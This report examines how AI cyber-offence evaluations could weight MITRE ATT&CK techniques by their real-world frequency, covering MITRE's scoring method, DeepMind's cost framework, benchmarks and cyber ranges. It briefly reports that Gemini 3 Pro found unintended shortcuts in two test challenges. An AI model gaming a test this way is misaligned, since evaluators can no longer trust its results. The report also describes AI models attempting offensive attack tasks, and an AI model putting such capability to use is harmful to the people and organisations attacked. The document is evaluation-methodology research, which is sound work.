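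Counts for merged techniques are fairly easy to convert, as long as the evaluator doesn't count the same event twice. Tactics that MITRE has divided are harder. If a source published only a total for Defense Evasion, an evaluator can't split it correctly without the original records. Totals for individual techniques are safer, because an evaluator can look up where each one went. For example, MITRE now lists Modify Registry under Defense Impairment, so its surge in Sightings would belong there today.

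New techniques have no past frequency in the data, even if attackers were already using them, because older records don't use their identifiers. This applies to the techniques involving AI that MITRE's October 2026 edition adds. The catalogue's size also affects unweighted coverage. A suite of 40 techniques covers about 18% of today's catalogue but would have covered about 21% of the one Cyentia used.

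Revisions are not always this large. Cyentia found that a typical new version changed about 10% of techniques in 2019 and 2020 but about 1% in 2021 and 2022. But sources rarely state which version they use, and Cyentia noticed outdated identifiers only when its software produced errors.

### How precise a weight can be

None of the sources is accurate enough to justify different weights for two techniques at 27.7% and 27.2%. Evaluators can use ranks, bands or intervals instead, depending on what data they have.

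Ranks allow comparisons between sources with different units, but they don't show how far apart techniques are. In Mandiant's 2025 list, first and second place are 6.3 points apart, while ninth and tenth are 0.2 points apart. Ranks also become unreliable further down. According to Cyentia, the top 15 techniques made up 90% of the first Sightings data, so the other 169 averaged about 0.06% each. With shares that small, a new rule at one contributor could change the order.

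Broad bands are the best choice for pooled data. An evaluator could call a technique common if at least three of four sources rank it in their top 15, as in Splunk's test, and put techniques with weaker support in a lower band. This would ignore most of the small differences caused by detection rules and labelling, but it would still favour techniques that all the sources are good at detecting.

Confidence intervals are useful when a source gives both the number of cases and the total. In 2022, two of 14 CISA alerts mentioned Obfuscated Files or Information, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 4% to 40%. In 2021, six of 13 did, which gives an interval of about 23% to 71%. The intervals overlap, so the apparent fall may be chance. They do not include errors from detection or from the choice of incidents, which can be much larger. For 2022, the three sources in the table above range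 from 14.3% to 51.4%, and an evaluator can calculate each suite's score with both values. If the ranking of two suites changes, the data are not enough to determine which has the better weighted coverage.

Attackers may use a technique even when a source gives no figure for it. Cyentia's 22 sources reported about 180 of the 594 techniques and sub-techniques, while Splunk, using four sources over three years, found more than 400. By the 2024 edition, Splunk had a figure for almost every technique. Das and colleagues mapped 150 reports from 2015 to 2026 and found 146 different sub-techniques, compared with 59 in Cyentia's study. Other sources had therefore already reported, or would later report, much of what Cyentia's sources left out.

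How much a technique's absence from a source shows depends on the source. A technique missing from Mandiant's top ten for 2025 could still be very common, with a frequency as high as 23.8%. A full list of the techniques seen in 400 investigations would be much more informative. If investigators would reliably have noticed a technique and none of them did, its true frequency is probably below about 0.75%. This reasoning fails for a technique such as searching public websites for staff names, because investigators would seldom see it. The evaluator should mark the frequency of such a technique as unknown and calculate the score twice, once with a weight of zero and once with the highest weight that seems plausible.

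## How are counts turned into weights, and what do the weights do to a coverage score?

After choosing a source, an evaluator must turn its counts into weights, and this step can change a coverage score as much as the choice of source does. One documented method is Top ATT&CK Techniques, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published in 2022 to help security teams rank techniques.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top Attack Technique Methodology* gives each technique scores between 0 and 1 for prevalence, choke point and actionability, then combines them into one score. The choke-point score is higher if many other techniques lead into and out of the technique, and the actionability score is higher if many public detections and mitigations exist for it.

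Only parts of this method suit evaluations of AI models. Prevalence works reasonably well if the aim is a suite that resembles real attacks. The choke-point score is only partly useful, and actionability can shift weights in the wrong direction.

### Prevalence and the age of a sighting

The Center counts sightings, but older ones count for less:

**raw prevalence = sum of the age weights of all the technique's sightings**

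Three settings determine the age weight. The first is the number of days for which a sighting keeps its full weight of 1. The second is the number of days over which the weight then declines, and the third is the minimum at which it stops. Assuming that the decline follows a straight line, the weight during that period is:

**age weight = 1 − (1 − minimum) × (age − full-weight days) ÷ decline days**

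Suppose an evaluator gives sightings full weight for 180 days, then lowers the weight over the next 360 days to a minimum of 0.2. A sighting from 100 days ago counts as 1, one from 360 days ago as 0.6, and one from three years ago as 0.2.

These settings can change which of two techniques ranks higher. If one technique has 1,000 sightings from the past six months and another has 3,000 that are all at least two years old, a minimum weight of 0.2 gives them scores of 1,000 and 600. A minimum of 0.5 raises the second score to 1,500, which puts that technique first. Neither minimum is more correct, so an evaluator who uses age weights should publish the settings.

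Users also choose the date that counts as "today". According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Understanding the Spreadsheet*, a guide to the file behind the project's online calculator, they should set it to the latest date for which they have data. The documented method uses the first Sightings data, which end on 31 July 2021, so an attack from that month counts in full however long ago it was. If someone entered a date in October 2026 with the settings above, every sighting would be over five years old and would have a weight of 0.2. Age would then make no difference to the ranking, and if the minimum weight were zero instead, every technique would score zero.

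Age weighting makes sense for an evaluator who wants to know whether a suite resembles current attacks. But it magnifies the effect of changes in detection, because the newest records count most. For example, age weights would make the unexplained surge in Modify Registry look even larger.

### The cutoff for very common techniques

Raw prevalence scores are extremely uneven, which causes a problem when the Center converts them to a scale from 0 to 1. If it simply divides every score by the highest one, a few techniques score close to 1 and nearly all the others close to 0.

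The Center's solution is a percentile cutoff. Techniques at or above the cutoff score 1, and the Center divides the rest by the score at the cutoff:

**prevalence = raw prevalence ÷ raw prevalence at the cutoff, up to a maximum of 1**

The table below shows the effect on four invented raw scores if the cutoff is 500. The last column uses logarithms, which are another common way to compress uneven data but aren't part of MITRE's method.

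| Raw score | Divided by the highest | Cutoff at 500 | Logarithm ÷ highest logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| **First technique's share of the total weight** | **94%** | **45%** | **41%** |

Dividing every score by the highest one doesn't change weighted coverage, because the covered weights and the total are divided by the same number. A suite that tests only the first technique gets 94% before and after the division. Applying the cutoff lowers that suite's coverage to 45% and raises the coverage of a suite that tests the other three techniques from 6% to 55%.

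The cutoff therefore changes what weighted coverage measures. The 94% is a share of observed technique use, but the 45% is only a share of points, and the evaluator decided how many points the most common techniques could get.

The Center's example is a cutoff at the 90th percentile. In the first Sightings data, which include 184 techniques, about 18 would score 1. Cyentia found that the top 15 made up 90% of these sightings, so the cutoff removes the differences among the techniques with the most data. If the weights were plain counts, a suite with tasks for just those 15 would have weighted coverage of 90%. With the cutoff, and an average score of 0.1 (an invented figure) for the remaining 166 techniques, the same suite would get 43%.

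Treating the top 18 techniques alike is reasonable because the sources disagree so much on their order. But the method still assigns precise scores to the next 166, even though their counts are the smallest and their order is even harder to trust. Broad bands for the whole list would be more consistent.

Logarithmic weights preserve the order of the highest-scoring techniques, but they depend on how much data the source has. If every raw score in the table were ten times higher, the lowest-scoring technique's weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.4, even though the relative frequencies would be the same.

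### Choke points

The choke-point score is based on the idea that blocking one technique can disrupt many attacks. The Center's example is Windows Management Instrumentation, a part of Windows for managing computers. Attackers who have used it can go on to many other techniques.

To find choke points, MITRE's analysts read public threat reports and counted how many other techniques come immediately before and after each technique. The counts started from fixed values, with none before and one after for techniques used in reconnaissance or in preparing an attack. Techniques under Impact, such as defacing a website, started with one before and none after, because the analysts treated them as the attacker's final objective. All other techniques started with one before and one after.

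The Center then puts both counts on a scale from 0 to 1:

**scaled count = (count − lower limit) ÷ (upper limit − lower limit)**

Any count below the lower limit becomes 0, and any count above the upper limit becomes 1. The score is a weighted average of the two results:

**choke-point score = before-weight × scaled count before + after-weight × scaled count after**

The two weights add up to 1. By default, one technique before counts as much as one after, so both weights are 0.5 if the limits are the same on each side. If the limits are 1 and 11 on both sides, a technique with 11 before it and 9 after it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. A technique with one before it and none after it scores 0.

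With these settings, a technique that has at most one other before it can't score above 0.5, however many follow it. This is a serious weakness for evaluations of AI models. The 2021 ransomware attack began with a malicious Word document, and none of the later steps could have happened if the attackers hadn't got in. An evaluator can learn very little about how much depends on an emailed document by counting the techniques that usually come before it.

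The counts also don't measure how difficult a technique is. Microsoft, which took part in the project, uses Process Injection as an example of a choke point. The technique is so common in Picus's malware samples that many attackers must already have software that does it for them. Many attacks may therefore use Process Injection without failing at that step. MITRE's analysts didn't measure how difficult techniques are or how often they fail, so what they call a choke point isn't necessarily a bottleneck for attackers.

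Choke points are more useful for deciding how to combine tasks. If many techniques lead into and out of Process Injection, a suite could test whether a model can reach it from several starting points and then continue the attack. This would test whether the model can link techniques, as attackers have to, whereas coverage counts each technique separately.

In *Prioritization of the Detection Engineering Backlog*, Prager and Leidy (2022), of the security consultancy SpecterOps, apply the term within a single technique, looking for steps that the different ways of carrying it out have in common. An evaluator could do the same. If all the known ways to steal passwords from memory require access to the same process, a task that tests this access would be more useful than one that tests a single tool's commands.

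The Center calls its analysis "highly subjective". It suggests that future versions might use machine learning to map the paths an attacker could take, and Microsoft proposes linking the analysis to Attack Flow, a format for recording the sequence of actions in an attack. Even with a perfect map, using the choke-point score as a second source of weights would probably reward common techniques again, because a technique that appears in many reports gives analysts more chances to find others before and after it.

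### Actionability

For actionability, the Center counted the detections for each technique in four public collections: MITRE's Cyber Analytics Repository and those of Elastic, Sigma and Splunk. It counted mitigations in two lists of security controls, the CIS Critical Security Controls and NIST 800-53. The formula has the same form as the one for choke points:

**actionability = detection-weight × scaled detections + mitigation-weight × scaled mitigations**

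The lower limits are 0, and the upper limits are 100 detections and 55 mitigations, above which extra ones add nothing. The Center introduced the limits partly because it hadn't checked the collections for duplicates or for rules that no longer work. One rule for PowerShell running an encoded command and another for PowerShell running Mimikatz both count in full.

To find the two weights, the Center first decides how many detections a mitigation is worth. The spreadsheet's default is two. One extra mitigation raises the score by the mitigation-weight divided by 55, and one extra detection raises it by the detection-weight divided by 100. The first increase has to be twice the second:

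**mitigation-weight ÷ 55 = 2 × detection-weight ÷ 100**

The mitigation-weight is therefore 1.1 times the detection-weight. The two weights add up to 1, so they are about 0.52 and 0.48. A technique with 50 detections and 11 mitigations scores 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.2, or about 0.34. One with 130 detections and no mitigations scores 0.48, the maximum from detections alone.

Rootkits, which hide malicious software deep inside a computer's system, score 0. The Center found no detections or mitigations for them in any of the collections. It believes that stopping rootkits would take defenders disproportionate effort, and that they could do more good elsewhere. The Center acknowledges that some organisations consider stealthy techniques at least as important as others, and its methodology lets users choose which detections and controls to count.

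An actionability weight makes sense for a security team with limited time, but it is close to the opposite of what an evaluator needs when testing what AI adds to attackers' abilities. If a new model could write working rootkits and older models couldn't, the weight would make this change count for less because defenders have few ready-made defenses against rootkits.

In another example, from CrowdStrike, a security company that sponsored the project, malicious traffic hidden in ordinary encrypted web connections scores very low because defenders usually can't read it in time. Stolen passwords score very high because a defender can lock the account or reset the password. Yet an attacker may well prefer the technique that defenders can't easily stop.

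Inverting the score wouldn't solve the problem. A technique may have few public detections because it is hard to detect, new, or rarely used, and the count doesn't distinguish between these reasons. It also doesn't show whether the existing rules work, so 40 poor rules raise the score more than one excellent rule. Evaluators who want to account for defences would do better to run a task with real defences switched on and record whether the model gets past them.

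### Combining the three scores

The Center combines the three components into an overall score. CrowdStrike adds that they have different weights but doesn't give the values. These values matter a great deal, as two invented techniques show:

| | Prevalence | Choke point | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique X | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Technique Y | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the overall score is a weighted sum and each component counts for a third, both techniques score 0.50. If prevalence counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, X scores 0.70 and Y 0.38. If actionability counts for 60% instead, X scores 0.38 and Y 0.66. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a technique ranks highly because attackers use it or because defenders can stop it if an evaluation gives only the combined weights.

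The calculator also adjusts the overall score to the user's network. Users rate how well they monitor processes, files, networks, cloud services and hardware on a four-option scale from "None" to "High", and they can filter the results by operating system. This is useful to a hospital or a bank that knows its own systems. An AI developer would have to invent a defender to describe, so two developers could get different weights from the same attack data.

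Two practitioners, Prager and Leidy, recommend the calculator only for ranking techniques within a priority level that a security team has already set on other grounds. Their top level covers known gaps in the organisation's defences, the second covers techniques that attackers have tried against the organisation, and the third covers reports of attacks on others. A team with 15 requests at the top level could use the calculator to decide which to handle first. Prager and Leidy also warn that ATT&CK was "never designed to be empirically scored".

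Evaluators could follow the same order. A team whose suite has no task for, say, moving from one computer to another should add one regardless of the technique's exact weight. Weights are more useful afterwards, when the team has several possible tasks and time to build only a few.

The project's ransomware list shows how much the choice of attackers affects the result. The Center's partners examined 22 cases, which Microsoft describes as attacks and CrowdStrike describes as groups. They were probably groups, because the spreadsheet records how many groups have used each technique. The list's top ten includes Data Encrypted for Impact and Inhibit System Recovery, which means deleting backups or disabling other ways to restore a system. Neither technique is in the top ten of the second Sightings analysis or of Mandiant's figures for 2025.

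A suite without an encryption task would therefore lose much more of its coverage score under ransomware weights than under general ones. Neither set of weights is better for every purpose, so evaluators have to decide which attackers they mean before calculating a score. Frequencies are also imprecise when they come from a small number of attacker groups. With 22 groups, one more or one fewer group using a technique changes its frequency by 4.5 percentage points.

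### Plans for a new version

Sundar (2026), who directs research and development at the Center, announced a renewal of the method for this year, called TAT2, in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*. The plan changes the data for two of the components. Prevalence will be based on public threat reports by security companies. Actionability will be based on newer material, namely the Detection Strategies that ATT&CK introduced in version 18 and the mitigations in Mappings Explorer, the Center's collection of links between techniques and security controls.

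Sundar's description of TAT2 doesn't mention choke points, which may mean that the Center intends to drop them. But MITRE's description of the method on the project's current page still lists all three components. The previous page, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques V1*, is labeled an old version and refers readers to the current one, although both pages describe the method in the same words. It is therefore unclear whether the new scoring is already in use.

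The change in data would affect anyone who reuses the weights. Companies' reports are more recent than sightings, but they count different things, while sightings all share one unit. Unless the Center converts the companies' figures to ranks or bands, the new prevalence scores could combine figures with different denominators. The scores could also understate routine behaviour, which public reports tend to leave out.

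Organisations will apply TAT2 to their own threats and defences, so it won't produce a fixed list of top techniques. MITRE has already applied the existing version this way for an Australian government sponsor, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report*. This flexibility suits defenders, but if an AI evaluation is described only as "weighted with MITRE's method", readers won't be able to tell which weights it used. Other researchers could reproduce the score only if the evaluator also published the data, the settings and the resulting weight of each technique.

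### Two suites and four ways to score them

The following example weights techniques only by prevalence, and all the weights are invented. Suite A covers the two most common of five techniques, and Suite B covers the other three. Each column gives the weights under one method and the resulting coverage.

| Technique | Covered by | Equal weights | Frequency weights | Cutoff at 0.30 | Minimum weight of 0.10 |
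|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suite A | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Suite A | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Suite B | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Suite B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Suite B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **Coverage of Suite A** | | **40%** | **75%** | **63%** | **68%** |
| **Coverage of Suite B** | | **60%** | **25%** | **37%** | **32%** |

The five frequency weights, for example, add up to 1.40. Suite A covers 1.05 of that, or 75%, and Suite B covers 0.35, or 25%. With the minimum, the total rises to 1.55 and Suite A's share falls to about 68%.

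**Equal weights** make Suite B look better because it has tasks for more techniques. One of its three techniques never appears in the data and another is rare, but each adds 20 points, as much as the most common technique. Defenders who try to fill in every box of the matrix make a similar mistake, which CrowdStrike calls "ATT&CK bingo".

**Frequency weights** put Suite A far ahead, but the weighted scores show almost nothing about techniques 4 and 5. If Suite B's developers removed the tasks for both techniques, its score would fall only from 25% to 21%. Removing just the task for technique 5 wouldn't change the score. If developers cared only about the weighted score, they would have little reason to build or keep such tasks.

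A technique also gets the same weight of zero whether attackers don't use it, the sources can't detect it, or it is too new to have any records. For example, weights from Sightings would be zero for the techniques involving AI that MITRE added in October 2026, even though the same edition of ATT&CK records an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

**The cutoff** brings the two suites' scores closer together by giving technique 3 the same weight as techniques 1 and 2. The weights then no longer show that technique 1 is twice as common as technique 3. That loss is acceptable if the data can't support the difference, but not if all the reliable sources agree on it. Technique 5 still has a weight of zero because its count is zero.

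**A minimum weight** ensures that every technique affects the score, but the evaluator has to choose the minimum without data to base it on. In the example, technique 4 has been observed and technique 5 hasn't, yet both end up with a weight of 0.10, so the score no longer reflects that difference.

A small minimum weight can also dominate the result when it applies to a whole catalogue. If an evaluator raised every technique below 1% in the first Sightings data to 1%, the 169 techniques outside the top 15 would have about 65% of the total weight instead of 10%. The result would be much closer to an ordinary count of techniques than to a measure of what attackers usually do.

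It is therefore worth checking what minimum would reverse the result. In the example, the suites tie at a minimum of 0.35, and Suite B leads above that. A minimum of 0.35 would be more than half the weight of the most common technique, which is hard to justify for a technique nobody has observed, so the conclusion that Suite A covers more of what attackers usually do is fairly safe. If the suites had changed places at a minimum of 0.02, the evaluator would have no good basis for ranking them.

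A minimum weight works better if it applies not to every technique but only to those the sources would probably have missed, such as reading a company's staff list online. Raising the weight of a technique that investigators would reliably have noticed would only make the suite less like real attacks.

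## Which AI cyber evaluations use real-world frequency, and how?

Evaluators can use data on real attacks to choose which attacks to test, to justify individual tasks or to calculate a score. The first two uses are fairly common. The closest example of the third is a framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2025. Google DeepMind lists frequency weights among the framework's parts, but gives no values for them and reports unweighted solve rates.

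### How DeepMind chose its attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind compare their framework to a measure of inflation. It is meant to track the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks as AI models improve, just as statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods. Evaluators follow four stages: they choose the attacks, find the bottlenecks in each, test a model on those bottlenecks, and combine the results into a score for how much the model could lower attackers' costs.

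To fill the basket, the researchers analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. The paper's abstract describes these as "AI involvement in cyber incidents", but many fell well short of being incidents. The paper's examples include researching a published vulnerability, generating fake company profiles and brainstorming ideas for a publicity campaign. The researchers also used broader records of attacks, namely Mandiant's threat intelligence and a database of significant cyber events from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank.

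They chose attack types by three criteria: how often the type appears in real incidents, how severe its effects can be, and how much attackers would probably gain from AI. This left seven types:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
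- zero-day attacks, which exploit vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious scripts in web pages that other people visit

Frequency influenced this choice, but outsiders can't tell how much, because Rodriguez and colleagues give no prevalence figures for the seven types and don't explain how they weighed the three criteria. They call SQL injection "highly prevalent", but they justify including zero-day attacks by pointing to advanced attackers and severe consequences.

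The seven types also don't match the entries in ATT&CK. Phishing is a listed technique, but malware can involve dozens of techniques, and "zero-day" describes what defenders know about a vulnerability rather than what the attacker does with it. An evaluator therefore couldn't weight the seven types simply by looking up their frequencies in Sightings or Mandiant's report.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies use frameworks such as ATT&CK to set out the steps of an attack. It then recommends detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages and the estimated impact. The list doesn't include frequency, so a company could follow the advice with a plausible scenario that has never happened.

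### From bottlenecks to a cost score

In the second stage, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks, the steps that cause attackers the most trouble, using Mandiant's data and a survey of experts on attack costs. For phishing, they list gathering information about the target, creating the malicious file or link, and getting it to the victim. For SQL injection, they include finding a vulnerable input field and getting past the website's firewall. The paper's appendix lists bottlenecks for six of the seven types, omitting cross-site scripting.

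The third stage is to build tests for these bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest four ways to measure how much a model reduces the resources an attack needs: how long the model takes compared with a human or other tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the attacker still needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. The fourth stage combines the measurements into a "cost differential score".

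A price index usually weights each good by how much households spend on it, which depends on both its price and the quantity they buy. Following the comparison with inflation, a cyberattack score would weight each step by the effort it takes as well as its frequency, so a technique that attackers use constantly but finish in seconds would get little weight. Rodriguez and colleagues mention only prevalence as the basis for their weights.

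They also don't report a numerical cost score for any model, but they include a heat map of potential cost reductions by attack type and stage, along with the share of challenges that the model solved. Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations, supplied the 50 challenges and had kept them private so that they wouldn't end up in a model's training data. Some require the model to find and exploit a vulnerability in a single machine or service. Others test whether it can avoid detection or reach a broader goal in a simulated network.

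Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both basic checks, 4 of 8 easy challenges, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in commands or kept trying minor variations of an approach that didn't work. The researchers concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. This result is too old to indicate anything about current models.

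### Weights without values

The paper's list of benchmark components includes a set of relative weights for techniques at each stage of an attack, "based on prevalence in the wild". It doesn't give the weights themselves, their unit or the data behind them. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a summary on DeepMind's website, doesn't mention the weights.

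The choice of weights could have made a large difference. Rodriguez and colleagues report solve rates for four groups of skills, and the table below combines these rates using two sets of invented weights.

| Skill | Solve rate | Weights favouring exploitation (invented) | Weights favouring operational security (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 10 | 60 |
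| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 60 | 10 |
| Malware development | 30% | 20 | 20 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 10 | 10 |
| **Weighted performance** | | **15%** | **32%** |

With equal weights, the result would be about 22%. So the same test results can produce one score twice as high as another, and readers can't tell which is closer to the score DeepMind's weights would have given.

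Weights from other sources would also be hard to apply. The paper lists 32 representative techniques across the seven stages. Some are ATT&CK techniques, such as Exploit Public-Facing Application. Others, such as "Weak Randomness" and "HTTP header attack", are software flaws or attacks that aren't techniques in ATT&CK, so the frequency data don't cover them.

Of Mandiant's top ten techniques for 2025, only Exploit Public-Facing Application is on DeepMind's list. If the ten were weighted by Mandiant's percentages, DeepMind's list would cover about 9% of the total weight (27.7 out of 301.6). This probably understates what the challenges test, because the list is only representative, the model has to run commands in every challenge, and some of the evasion challenges may involve disguising files or deleting traces. Still, such a low figure would give a developer good reason to check whether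 the suite neglects routine attacker behaviour.

### How often attackers use a technique, and how often they ask AI about it

DeepMind's paper includes two kinds of frequency. The weights are supposed to reflect how often attackers use each technique, while a chart of the reconnaissance stage shows how often attackers used AI for different activities within that stage.

These frequencies can rank the same techniques in opposite orders. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, attackers use a remote desktop connection in 500 and ask an AI model for help with it in 10. They research the victim's staff in 200 and use AI for this in 120. Remote desktop is the more common technique, but staff research accounts for 12 times as many uses of AI. Counts of AI use, like those from Anthropic's banned accounts, reflect which techniques attackers want help with.

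Sightings lacks many reconnaissance techniques, so weights based on it would make this stage count for almost nothing. Weights based on AI misuse could make reconnaissance one of the most important stages. DeepMind's examples of misuse include several kinds of research on targets, because the company that runs the model can see the requests.

Data on AI misuse may also be unrepresentative. Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts from a larger group of banned accounts because they had enough detail to map to ATT&CK. The sample therefore excludes attackers who left few details, and they may have used AI for different purposes.

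The pattern could also change quickly. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told CyberScoop that many countries still seem to be experimenting with where AI fits into an attack. A stage may have many requests even though attackers tried AI there and found it disappointing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that incident reports and threat intelligence are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

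A third kind of frequency comes from the tests themselves. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches in which two teams of AI agents each defended one machine and attacked the other team's, and counted the ATT&CK techniques that appeared. The counts reflect what the agents did in 15 minutes on the available machines, which all ran Linux. Around 90% of Sightings records concern Windows, so an evaluator shouldn't use the counts to estimate what real attackers do.

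### What DeepMind did with the benchmark later

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives results from a later version of the benchmark. Its cybersecurity section reports how many challenges the model solved, without prevalence weights.

DeepMind focused on the original benchmark's 12 hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two cases it found an unintended shortcut, but DeepMind's experts thought it could probably have solved those challenges properly too.

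Google DeepMind had also prepared 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. A model might have to research the target, exploit a vulnerability, explore the network and then exploit a second vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Google DeepMind says the new set extends its tests to all seven attack types from the March paper, which implies that the first 50 challenges didn't cover them all. Weighting those 50 challenges by prevalence would not have corrected the omission, because there would have been no results to weight for the untested attack types.

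DeepMind's scoring method would also make weighting harder. DeepMind ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one succeeded. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can solve a challenge at all, but it gives a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts the same credit as one that succeeds every time. Multiplying these results by technique frequency would greatly overstate how useful an unreliable model is for routine attacks, so weighted scores should use the success rate per attempt.

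DeepMind says the tests should indicate the average cost reduction that attackers could expect in high-impact attacks. That average depends on how much weight each attack gets, which the published results leave to expert judgement. To model attack costs, DeepMind studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years. It chose them for their severity, and such attacks can differ greatly from the intrusions that make up most of the frequency data.

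### Incidents as evidence for individual tasks

Evaluators who don't calculate weights may still use real incidents to show that their tasks are relevant. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious activity that attackers spread across separate sessions with an AI model, lists 22 ATT&CK techniques with at least one incident for each. It lists four incidents for Network Service Discovery (finding out what services run on a network) and one for Service Stop (shutting down services on a victim's computer).

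Mehta and colleagues label the 35 entries in their catalogue by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI. In 18 entries someone directly observed attackers using AI, in four it is likely, and in five it is unconfirmed. Nobody claims that AI was involved in the other eight attacks.

These annotations show that a technique is relevant, but they would make poor weights. The entry for Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence, which covers attackers getting access to AI tools, cites all 22 incidents with observed or likely AI use. The other 21 techniques have 37 mentions combined. If an evaluator used mentions as weights, this technique would get 22 of 59, or 37% of the total. It would rank first because Mehta and colleagues looked for incidents involving AI, so its rank would not show how common it is among attackers in general. One espionage campaign would also add to the weights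 of seven other techniques.

MITRE's own evaluation project has a looser connection to incidents. *OCCULT* (2025) describes a method for testing AI models on offensive cyber operations. The method has three benchmarks, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Rodriguez and colleagues describe one as a multiple-choice test of offensive tactics. In other tests, models act as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a network under attack. Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral models did markedly better than earlier models.

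In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE: Russian APT28's LameHug, a Pilot for Future AI Cyber-Attacks*, Marissa Dotter, who worked on the project at MITRE, said that most existing tests were one-off or covered a narrow task, so the team wanted to evaluate models against real-world techniques in frameworks such as ATT&CK. A link to ATT&CK is evidence that attackers have used a technique, but it doesn't show how often.

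*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for paying attention to common techniques. It warns that a focus on novel, unlikely threats can miss the more common techniques and the ways AI might change them. It also recommends using ATT&CK to check that evaluations cover the whole attack chain and don't concentrate on one kind of threat, such as attacks on websites. But this recommendation is about breadth, so a suite with one task for each stage could satisfy it even if every task involved a rare technique.

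### What laboratories and institutes report

None of these evaluations has a published score that weights techniques in proportion to their frequency in real attacks. Such a score may exist elsewhere, for example in one of the many system cards that AI developers have published with their models in 2026. But DeepMind had prepared weights and still reported its results without them, which suggests that frequency weighting is not standard practice.

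Defenders do use prevalence in this explicit way. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) sorts 333 techniques into three priority levels. The top level includes techniques used by at least ten entities, techniques used by six to nine entities if ATT&CK lists no more than two data sources for detecting them, and techniques linked to certain vulnerabilities that ransomware attackers have exploited. The rule about data sources raises the priority of techniques that are hard to detect, so an evaluator who borrowed the levels would be measuring more than frequency.

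AI companies may have little use for frequency weights because many of their risk thresholds concern rare and severe capabilities. Jackson and colleagues found that the thresholds of Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Magic and OpenAI referred to developing exploits or finding zero-day vulnerabilities. If a model became able to find such vulnerabilities, its frequency-weighted score might barely change, even though the model could cross one of these thresholds.

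Outside evaluators increasingly use long scenarios instead of testing techniques separately. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, for example, requires models to work through several steps of an attack. Its tasks are private, so people without access to them can't calculate its weighted coverage.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In later tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

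Frequency weights don't fit this kind of test well, because the steps depend on each other. If a model can't get past the ninth of 32 steps, it won't complete the attack, even if real attackers rarely use the technique in that step. Giving the step a small weight because the technique is rare would hide why the attack failed.

Frequency can still affect a range through its design, because designers who model a range on real intrusions will tend to include common techniques more often. If 8 of the 32 steps involve searching the network, for example, searching makes up a quarter of the steps, whether or not the designers intended this as a weight. Designers could tag each step with its ATT&CK technique and publish the totals, so that readers could compare the range with frequency data without changing how AISI scores the models.

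## Are common techniques where AI would help attackers most?

Often they aren't, because attackers already carry out many common techniques reliably. If a step almost never fails, AI can barely improve its success rate, even if it is part of nearly every attack. A rare technique that usually fails leaves much more room for AI to improve its success rate or cost.

The main argument against weighting an uplift evaluation by frequency is that AI may not help attackers most with common techniques. The arithmetic is simple, but its assumptions don't hold for some real attacks. The most direct evidence on which stages take attackers the most effort comes from a small survey about extreme cases.

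### When every step has to work

Suppose that an attack succeeds only if each of its steps does. Its success rate is then the product of the steps' rates:

**attack success = rate of step 1 × rate of step 2 × … × rate of the last step**

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack this way, with ATT&CK tactics as the steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the phases of an attack. In both papers, each rate is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have.

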